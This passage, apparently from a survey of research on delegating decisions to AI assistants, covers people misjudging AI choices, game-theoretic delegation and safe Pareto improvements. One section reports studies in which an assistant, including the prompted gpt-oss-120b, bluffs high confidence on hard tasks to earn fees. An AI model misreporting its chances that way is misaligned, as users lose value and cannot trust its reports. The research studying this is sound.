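In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. In eight of them, people correctly predicted the direction in which the AI would differ from them, but only 8% to 20% of the difference. In the bet with a 35% chance, they expected the AI to bet slightly more than people do, but it bet far less. The study's measure ignores direction, so this prediction counts as 15% of the way to the right answer.

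People also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted. They can't all have been right, because they were predicting the same AI. The pattern also appeared when they predicted a decision they hadn't made themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

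Frequent users of AI made no better predictions than other people. A second group of 300 people predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's and were much more accurate. They guessed that 56% would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, and 55% did. But they projected their own tastes onto other people about as much as the first group did onto the AI.

GPT-4o is an old model now, and it had to answer without reasoning or knowing anything about the user's tastes. Newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. The researchers think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto the AI will last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses.

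### When a better AI does more harm

The researchers use a model to work out how errors like these would affect a user who could delegate a decision. Nobody in the experiment did so.

Suppose she has to decide how much to give to a charity. The right amount varies between charities with a standard deviation of $10 (the numbers here are invented), and her loss is the square of her error. If she gives the usual amount without looking into the charity, she loses 100 on average. Finding out the right amount would take more time than avoiding that loss is worth. She can also let an AI decide.

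The AI gives $21 too much, but she notices only half of its bias. She expects to lose about 110 by using it, so she decides for herself. Then the developer improves the AI, and it now gives only $19 too much. She expects to lose about 90, so she lets it decide and loses 361. She would have been better off if the AI hadn't improved, or if she hadn't had access to it. A user who saw the whole bias would have used neither version.

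Projecting her own tastes onto the AI can have the same effect. Suppose an AI gives exactly what would suit the average user, and she wants to give $19 less. If she thinks the AI shares half of this difference, she expects it to be only $9.50 off and lets it decide, which again loses her 361. A user with a more unusual taste, who wants to give $21 less, does better. She makes the same mistake but expects the AI to be $10.50 off, so she decides for herself and loses only 100.

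The two errors together can also make a user delegate too little. The researchers don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula for her expected loss. Suppose the AI gives $30 more than suits the average user, and she also wants to give $30 more than average, so the AI would choose exactly the donation she wants. If she notices 15% of its bias and thinks it shares 40% of her difference from the average, close to what the experiment found, she expects it to give only $16.50 more than average. That would be $13.50 too little for her, an expected loss of about 182, so she doesn't use it.

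### Underestimating L

In the software example, L is the weight that the assistant gives to its own effort. If the user thinks L is 1 when it is really 6, and she can only order a method or leave the choice open, her mistake does not change what she does. She leaves the choice open and gets 7.2 instead of the 9.2 she expected, which is still more than the 6 she would have got from the best order.

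She can lose more by underestimating L if it changes her instruction, or if she can also forbid the stock fix:

| True L | L she assumes | Her instruction | She expects | She gets | Best she could have got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Open choice | 9.2 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 3 | Forbid the stock fix | 9.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 5 | Open choice | 7.2 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | Forbid the stock fix | 9.2 | 6 | 6 |

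When L is 8, the user ends up 3 worse off if she assumes it is 5. She is no worse off if she assumes it is 3, although that is a larger mistake, because the prohibition happens to be a good instruction at both 3 and 8. When L is 5 and she assumes 3, she would have done better without the right to forbid methods, because she would then have left the choice open and got 7.2.

If the user assumes that L is 1, an open choice and the prohibition look equally good to her. She should probably choose the prohibition in case she is wrong about L, because she could gain as much as 3 from it and would lose at most 1.2.

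The experiment with GPT-4o didn't ask people how much effort they expected the model to make. But if a user noticed only 15% of L, any value below about 11 would seem to her to be below 5/3. She could then leave the choice to an assistant with an L of 8, expect the best possible result, and get the stock fix every time.

### An assistant that wants the task

A user who isn't sure whether to delegate could ask the assistant how likely it is to succeed. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study what happens when the assistant gains from being chosen. In each round of their game:

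1. The assistant learns whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It then reports high or low confidence.
2. The user delegates the task for a fee of 0.10 or does it herself, which takes effort worth 0.50 to her and always succeeds. A finished task is worth 1.
3. If she delegates, she sees whether the assistant succeeds. Otherwise she learns nothing about how it would have done.

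A user who does the task herself is left with 0.50, so she should delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. An honest assistant always reports the truth, while a strategic one acts only to earn fees, which it receives even when it fails. Unlike a hostile AI, the strategic assistant has nothing to gain from her failure. Assistants also differ in ability, with able ones finding 80% of tasks easy and the others 20%.

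Suppose half of all assistants are honest and the other half strategic, and that, independently, half are able. In the last round a strategic assistant has no reputation left to protect, so it reports high confidence whatever the task. Out of 100 assistants, all 50 strategic ones and the 25 honest ones with easy tasks then report high confidence. Of these 75, 50 have easy tasks. The average chance of success across the 75 is 61.7%, so the user still delegates. If only 40 of the 100 were honest, the average would be 58.75%, and she would do every task herself.

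Paying only for success wouldn't stop this bluffing, because a 15% chance of a fee is still better than none. To stop it in the last round, the user would also need to fine the assistant about a fifth of the fee for each failure.

With two rounds to play, a strategic assistant has to consider how its report will affect its reputation. Suppose again that half of assistants are honest and half are able, and that every strategic assistant bluffs. If an assistant reports high confidence and succeeds, the user will delegate to it again. If it fails, the chance that it is honest falls from 50% to 13%, and she will stop delegating to it.

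A strategic assistant with a hard task can bluff, which earns it a fee now and a 15% chance of a second, or admit that the task is hard, which earns it nothing now. If all the other strategic assistants bluff, only honest ones admit this, so an admission wins the user's trust and guarantees the next fee. If the assistant gives weight δ to the first fee and 1 − δ to the second, it gains by bluffing when δ + 0.15(1 − δ) > 1 − δ, or when δ is above about 0.46.

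A more patient assistant bluffs only some of the time. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because if no assistant ever bluffed, the user would put every failure down to bad luck and bluffing would carry no risk. With these numbers, the patient assistant bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. At that rate, when an assistant admits a task is hard, the user is indifferent between trusting and not trusting it next time. If δ is 0.25, she trusts it 48% of the time, which makes bluffing and admitting equally good for the assistant.

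The result depends on the user's initial beliefs. If she trusts the assistant enough to use it again even after a failure, it always bluffs. It also always bluffs if she would stop using it after any delegated task, even a successful one, and the first fee matters more to it than the second. In some other equilibria it also understates its chances of success on easy tasks, but only if she thinks most assistants are strategic.

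### How one language model played

Arghal and colleagues gave the strategic assistant's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told the model its true chance of success and collected 4,000 reports, varying δ and the user's starting beliefs.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the user trusted it and δ was 0.65, it should always have bluffed, but it did so only 72% of the time. As predicted, it bluffed more when δ was above the 0.46 threshold. But it also bluffed more above that threshold when its reputation would have survived a failure, even though δ shouldn't have mattered in those cases.

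The researchers had also asked the model to predict its payoffs, and its reports usually matched its predictions, but the predictions were too low. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's figures implied only a 68% chance that she would. When its reputation was secure and the second fee was certain, it predicted only 44% of that fee.

The prompt told the model to maximise its payoff and said that it was a strategic agent whose reports didn't have to be true. The experiment therefore shows how the model plays this role, not whether it would exaggerate without being asked to. How often it bluffed also depended on the prompt's wording, with rates of up to 86% on hard tasks in other versions.

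In a second test, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points in it. When it was at least 90% confident, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

To see what this does to a user, apply the model's bluffing rates to 100 tasks. The table shows how much she gains compared with doing every task herself, if she already knows whether the assistant is able:

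| Assistant | It reports honestly | It bluffs and she believes it | It bluffs and she knows how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 20 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Less able | 5 | −15.2 | 0 |

Knowing about the bluffing helps the user if she has the less able assistant, because she can stop delegating and avoid the loss. It makes no difference if she has the more able one, because she knows that about 11 of its 90 high reports are bluffs but can't tell which, so she does best to accept them all.

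Arghal and colleagues make a similar comparison across all the starting beliefs in their experiment. A user who believes the model's reports loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest assistant. Most of this loss occurs because the reports contain less information than honest ones would, so she would still lose about 48% even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffs.

### How much to write down

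A user who doubts that an assistant will choose well can leave it less to decide. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution to brief a new team member on a project that would take months. Each participant had 20 minutes to write a brief for a human colleague and another 20 to write one for an AI. The briefs for colleagues averaged 175 words and those for the AI averaged 346.

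People mostly gave colleagues a goal and some reasons to care about it, but gave the AI lists of things to produce, sources to use and points at which to stop and ask. One designer, who was planning a home renovation, listed the city departments for the AI to consult, but said he wouldn't hire a person who didn't already know to go to the planning department. Another told the AI to report to him every day and added that it was otherwise free to explore, which nobody thought a colleague needed to be told.

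The participants gave several reasons for the difference. They expected the AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. One worried that if he told it to use a database, it would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain. They also thought it would keep going when it should stop and ask, and that it might draw on the wrong parts of its general knowledge. These are all reasons to expect a worse result when the AI chooses the method.

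But they also thought that an AI could read any amount of text without feeling overwhelmed or insulted, whereas a colleague's attention is scarce. This gives users less reason to keep their instructions to an AI brief, whatever it would do without them. A user who trusted an AI as much as a colleague might still write it a longer brief, so distrust isn't the only explanation for the extra length.

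A more detailed instruction can leave the user worse off, even if it takes no time to write. In the software example, forbidding the stock fix does so when L is between 4 and 7.

These professionals may be making the opposite mistake to the people who predicted GPT-4o's choices. Those people expected an AI to be too much like them, while the professionals expected it to understand them less well than a colleague would. Either group could be right or wrong regardless of the other, because an AI can share someone's tastes and still misread her instructions. Petridis and colleagues can't tell whether the longer briefs were justified, because no AI carried them out. But the coding agents often deleted or changed the wrong thing after a vague request, which suggests that the professionals had some reason to worry.

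They wanted an AI that would question a plan before starting on it, without their having to motivate it or be tactful. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI could first show the user a rough draft or do a small test run of the whole project, though they haven't built or tested either. In a literature review, for example, the AI might start with a few papers. If the user saw that it had begun its outline without sorting the papers into themes, she could order it to sort them and leave the rest of the method open.

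## Assistants that negotiate for different users

A user who knows exactly what her assistant will do can still get a bad result if it has to deal with another user's assistant. The AI systems that competed to advise one doctor all depended on her decision. In this section, each user has her own assistant, and an order to one assistant can change what the other does.

### Orders that the other side can see

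In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by having fewer choices. A user can strengthen her position by giving her assistant an instruction it can't depart from, provided the other side sees the instruction and knows it is final.

Suppose a used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and their assistants would normally agree on $9,000. The buyer publicly orders her assistant to pay no more than $8,200, then goes somewhere nobody can reach her. The owner's assistant can take $8,200 or lose the sale, so it accepts, and the buyer saves $800. But if she can phone her assistant and raise the limit, the owner's assistant can refuse to sell until she does, and she may lose the $800 saving.

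If the owner has meanwhile ordered his assistant to accept no less than $9,800, there is no sale, and each loses the $1,000 they would have gained. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes the same danger on a larger scale. Two AIs could each bind a successor to demand 60% of something without first seeing what the other has done. An AI could promise to back down if the demands clash, but the other AI could exploit that promise by demanding more.

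A visible order can also help both sides. In a simple game from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, one user's robot can steal from a shared resource or use it properly, and another user's robot can restrict access to it or leave it open. The first user's payoff comes first:

| | Restricted access | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
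| Use properly | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The first robot does better by stealing whether or not the second restricts access, so the second restricts it. The first user then gets 1 and the second gets 2. If the first user publicly orders her robot not to steal, the second robot opens access and both users get 4. A secret order would leave her with 0, because the second robot would still expect theft and restrict access.

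### When both users can give orders

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each user gets 3 if both assistants cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one assistant defects, its user gets 5 and the other user gets 0. Suppose also that an assistant maximises the two users' total payoff when it is free to choose.

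Two free assistants cooperate, because that gives a total of 6, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Each user gets 3. Now let each user order defection if she likes:

| | Second user leaves it open | Second user orders defection |
|---|---|---|
| First user leaves it open | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First user orders defection | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An assistant that is free to choose cooperates even when the other one has orders to defect, since a total of 5 is better than 2. The first user therefore gains by ordering defection whatever the second user does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he leaves the choice open, and 1 instead of 0 if he also orders defection. He reasons the same way, so both give the order and get 1 each.

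The claim that an extra order can't hurt a user depended on there being no other players, but here there is one. The second user's right to order defection hurts the first user by reducing the value of leaving the choice open from 3 to 0. Her own right to order defection doesn't hurt her, unlike the car buyer's right to raise her limit. Each user would accept the right if offered it, but both would be better off if neither had it.

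A conditional order can fix this problem. Suppose a user can also tell her assistant to cooperate if the other user has given this same order, and to defect otherwise. If both users do this, both get 3, and either would get at most 1 by switching to another instruction. The conditional order is never worse than a plain order to defect, and it is better when the other user gives it too. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite versions of this idea from the 1980s. The order requires each assistant to read the other's instructions, which is easier if the instructions are computer programs.

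### Changing the game without predicting it

The conditional order is attractive because both users know what they would get without it, but in many negotiations users don't know this. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the game of Chicken as an example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. In one version, if both dare, they crash and each loses 9. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3.

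The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each on average. But a driver who expects the other to swerve thinks he will get 5 without the toss, so he refuses it. Even a driver who doesn't expect the other to swerve has a reason to claim that he does.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's method doesn't require deciding who is right. By default, each user tells her assistant to play the game as well as it can, and the users may have no idea what the result will be. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to these instructions that leaves every user at least as well off as the default would have, no matter how the assistants would have played.

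In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert because it contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it invades the other, gaining 5 while its victim loses 5. Each country is therefore better off with an army whatever the other does, so by default both commissions raise one. They must still decide whether to claim the desert. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

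| Who claims the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | Scores the commissions must use without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the countries agreed to have no armies, there would be no risk of war, and each commission would do better by claiming the desert whatever the other did. Both would claim it, and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 would reject that agreement.

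So the countries also tell their commissions to treat a clash without armies as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions now face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices and reach the same row of the table as they would have with armies. Neither country's real payoff is lower in any row than it was with armies. If the commissions would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

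The countries can accept the new instructions without estimating how likely war is. Suppose each commission would otherwise have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, as in the only equilibrium that treats both countries alike. The countries would then have gone to war one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the countries would never have gone to war, the new instructions make no difference.

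Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5. Each country can tell its commission to follow the new rules if the other country does the same, and otherwise to claim the desert with an army. A country that breaks the agreement then faces that army and gets at most 0, which is the least it could have got by keeping the agreement.

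Both instructions must also be public and binding, for example through contracts that pay the commissions according to the new scores. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements that depend on promises the other side can verify only after the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider who decides which game other people play.

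### What the guarantee depends on

One of Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how the commissions play. This may be wrong if the commissions can make binding promises of their own or will meet again.

The other assumption is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the choices and the scale of the payoffs. People don't always do this. Schelling observed that they often coordinate on whichever choice stands out, and a choice can stand out because of its name. Bobbesia might also worry that Aliceland's commissioners will be bolder when nobody can die, whatever their contract pays them. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a full description of the game should include any context that matters,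 but then a war and a clash between unarmed leaders may no longer count as the same game.

The scoring trick also fails if the assistants care about the real payoffs and their users can't change that. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for changes that keep the real incentives in place. In Chicken, the drivers could agree to swerve in any case and let their assistants play the game on paper, with payments to make the result count:

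- If only one assistant dares, its user receives 2 from the other user, which leaves them with 5 and 1.
- If both dare, each user pays 12 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, just as a crash would have.
- If both swerve, nobody pays anything.

Before the game, the outsider buys the right to receive this 24 if both assistants dare. If each dares one time in six, both do so one time in 36, and the right is worth about 0.67. The users split the price and otherwise face the same payoffs as before, so each gains about 0.33 whatever happens. The outsider must have no way to influence the assistants, because he profits when both dare.

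Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 350,000 random two-player games. Payments between the players, even without an outsider, made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did. But the payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use.

Some games have several safe improvements even without payments. If the countries could also agree that Aliceland gets the desert whenever both claim it peacefully, Aliceland would prefer that rule and Bobbesia the original one, so they would disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever rule the other demands, since either one prevents the war.

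A guarantee that covers every case can also rule out better deals. In another of their games, the assistants might give 4 to one user and 0 to the other, with each user equally likely to get the 4. The users would then average 2 each, although another outcome would give them both 3. No safe improvement can always deliver that outcome, because the user who would have got 4 would get only 3.

### Why a user might still refuse

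According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld himself raised the objection that the guarantee compares the new instructions only with the default, and a user might do better with something else. If Aliceland could commit first, it could publicly order its commission to claim the desert with an army. Bobbesia's best response would be to give up the desert, and Aliceland would be sure of a payoff of 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer, in a similar case, that the other side may resist out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation.

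A safe improvement may also change what people do before it takes effect. Suppose Aliceland knows that a clash will be harmless and appoints a commissioner who always claims the desert. This guarantees Aliceland at least 1. Bobbesia's commission still has to treat a clash as a war, so it gives up the desert and Bobbesia gets 0. If the threat of a real war would have led Aliceland to appoint someone more cautious, Bobbesia might have got 1 or 2 without the agreement.

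The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two rules against this. The first requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if the other party hadn't joined. Aliceland's commissioner passes this test because he claims the desert in any case. The second requires a party to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other party wouldn't join. Aliceland fails this test because, with that knowledge, it would have appointed someone else. Researchers disagree about whether the second rule is necessary. It is also harder to follow, since it covers every decision leading up to the negotiation.

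*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) doesn't assume any default. Each party negotiates through a program that makes the same demands it would have made anyway. If the demands clash, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. For example, if one party demands half of something while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device, they could agree to fight over it without the device.

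They also show when each party would choose to take part. Among other conditions, the parties must commit at the same time and be able to check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. Each must also believe that a party that stays out won't bargain harder against those who join. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to find out which of these conditions are necessary.

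### Misaligned assistants and uncooperative ones

When two assistants produce a bad result, one of them may have pursued the wrong goal, or both may have served their users faithfully and failed to cooperate. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish these problems with four measures:

| | An assistant and its user | The assistants as a group |
|---|---|---|
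| Alignment | How similar its preferences are to hers | How similar their preferences are to one another |
| Capability | How close it comes to its best response to what the others do | How far they get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest total payoff |

In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway, worth 6, or a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers its value for each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they took turns on the motorway, each would average 4. When the passengers want exactly what their cars want, this loss of 1 comes purely from a failure to cooperate.

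Now suppose, with invented preferences, that the first passenger likes the sea, so the beach road is worth 6 to her and the motorway 2. Her car takes the crowded motorway anyway, so she gets −1 and the other passenger gets 3, an average of 1. A car that shared her preferences would take the beach road, and both passengers would get 6. Better cooperation between the original cars wouldn't have achieved this, because the first car had the wrong goal.

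Sourbut and his co-authors derive a limit on how much the users can lose. It is simplest when each assistant has its user's payoffs and makes no mistakes of its own. The users' average payoff then falls short of the best possible average by at most

(1 − C)(w* − w₀),

where C is the assistants' capability as a group, w* is the best average and w₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium. When both cars take the motorway, C is 0 and the limit is 4 − 3 = 1, exactly what the passengers lose. The general formula adds terms for misalignment, for individual mistakes, and for assistants whose payoffs are on a different scale from their users'.

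The scale matters even if the assistants are faithful and cooperate perfectly. Suppose one assistant counts each unit of its user's payoff as 10 and the other counts each unit as 1. If they maximise the total of their own payoffs, they will accept a loss of up to 10 units for the second user in exchange for a gain of 1 unit for the first. Nobody could then improve one user's result without harming the other's, but the users' combined payoff might be much lower than it could have been.

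In random games with about ten outcomes, the users' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, presumably because assistants can coordinate fairly easily in such small games. Alignment is also easier to estimate from data, because a researcher judging capability has to observe the assistants both alone and together, then compare their performance with results they may never have produced.

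### Adviser, coach or delegate

The users in that model can't act for themselves, but people in the *Choose Your Agent* experiment (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) could decide on every turn whether to use their AI. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random. Players earned more if their chips gained value.

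Each group played three games, in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

- An *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change before sending it.
- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had already planned.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or veto it.

The same AI, based on Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash model, served as the adviser, the coach and the delegate. Players who used the adviser or the coach still chose the final move, while those who used the delegate left that choice to the AI. The table shows each group's gain as a share of the largest possible gain. The figures for groups without AI come from an earlier experiment.

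| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Offers made with AI | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | – | 54% |
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | 62% |

People liked the adviser best, but groups gained most when they had access to the delegate. The evidence for that gain is fairly weak. If the delegate had no effect, a difference this large between these groups and those without AI would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help.

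This is probably because the delegate proposed larger and less even swaps than people do. People often prefer to trade chips one for one, which seems fair but misses better trades when they value the colours differently. The adviser could suggest the same large swaps, but players changed about 30% of its offers before sending them. With the coach, they kept about 70% of their original offers.

The delegate's offers also seem to have helped the other players. People who had access to a delegate but made all their offers themselves earned 21.8% of the group's possible gain. Those who let it make at least one offer earned 20.1%, and people in groups without AI earned 17.9%. The difference between 21.8% and 17.9% isn't statistically significant after correction either. Players also chose whether to use the delegate, so those who didn't may already have been better traders.

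But the offers are consistent with this pattern. People tended to gain more from accepting a delegate's offer than from accepting other offers, while the delegate's own user gained slightly less on average. If that holds up, a player might do best when she makes her own offers and the other two players delegate theirs.

Many players who wanted no AI said they didn't trust it or wanted to stay in control. Zhu and colleagues had deliberately not told them that, in simulations, the AI traded better than people, and each player made only three offers per game, so they had little chance to find out.
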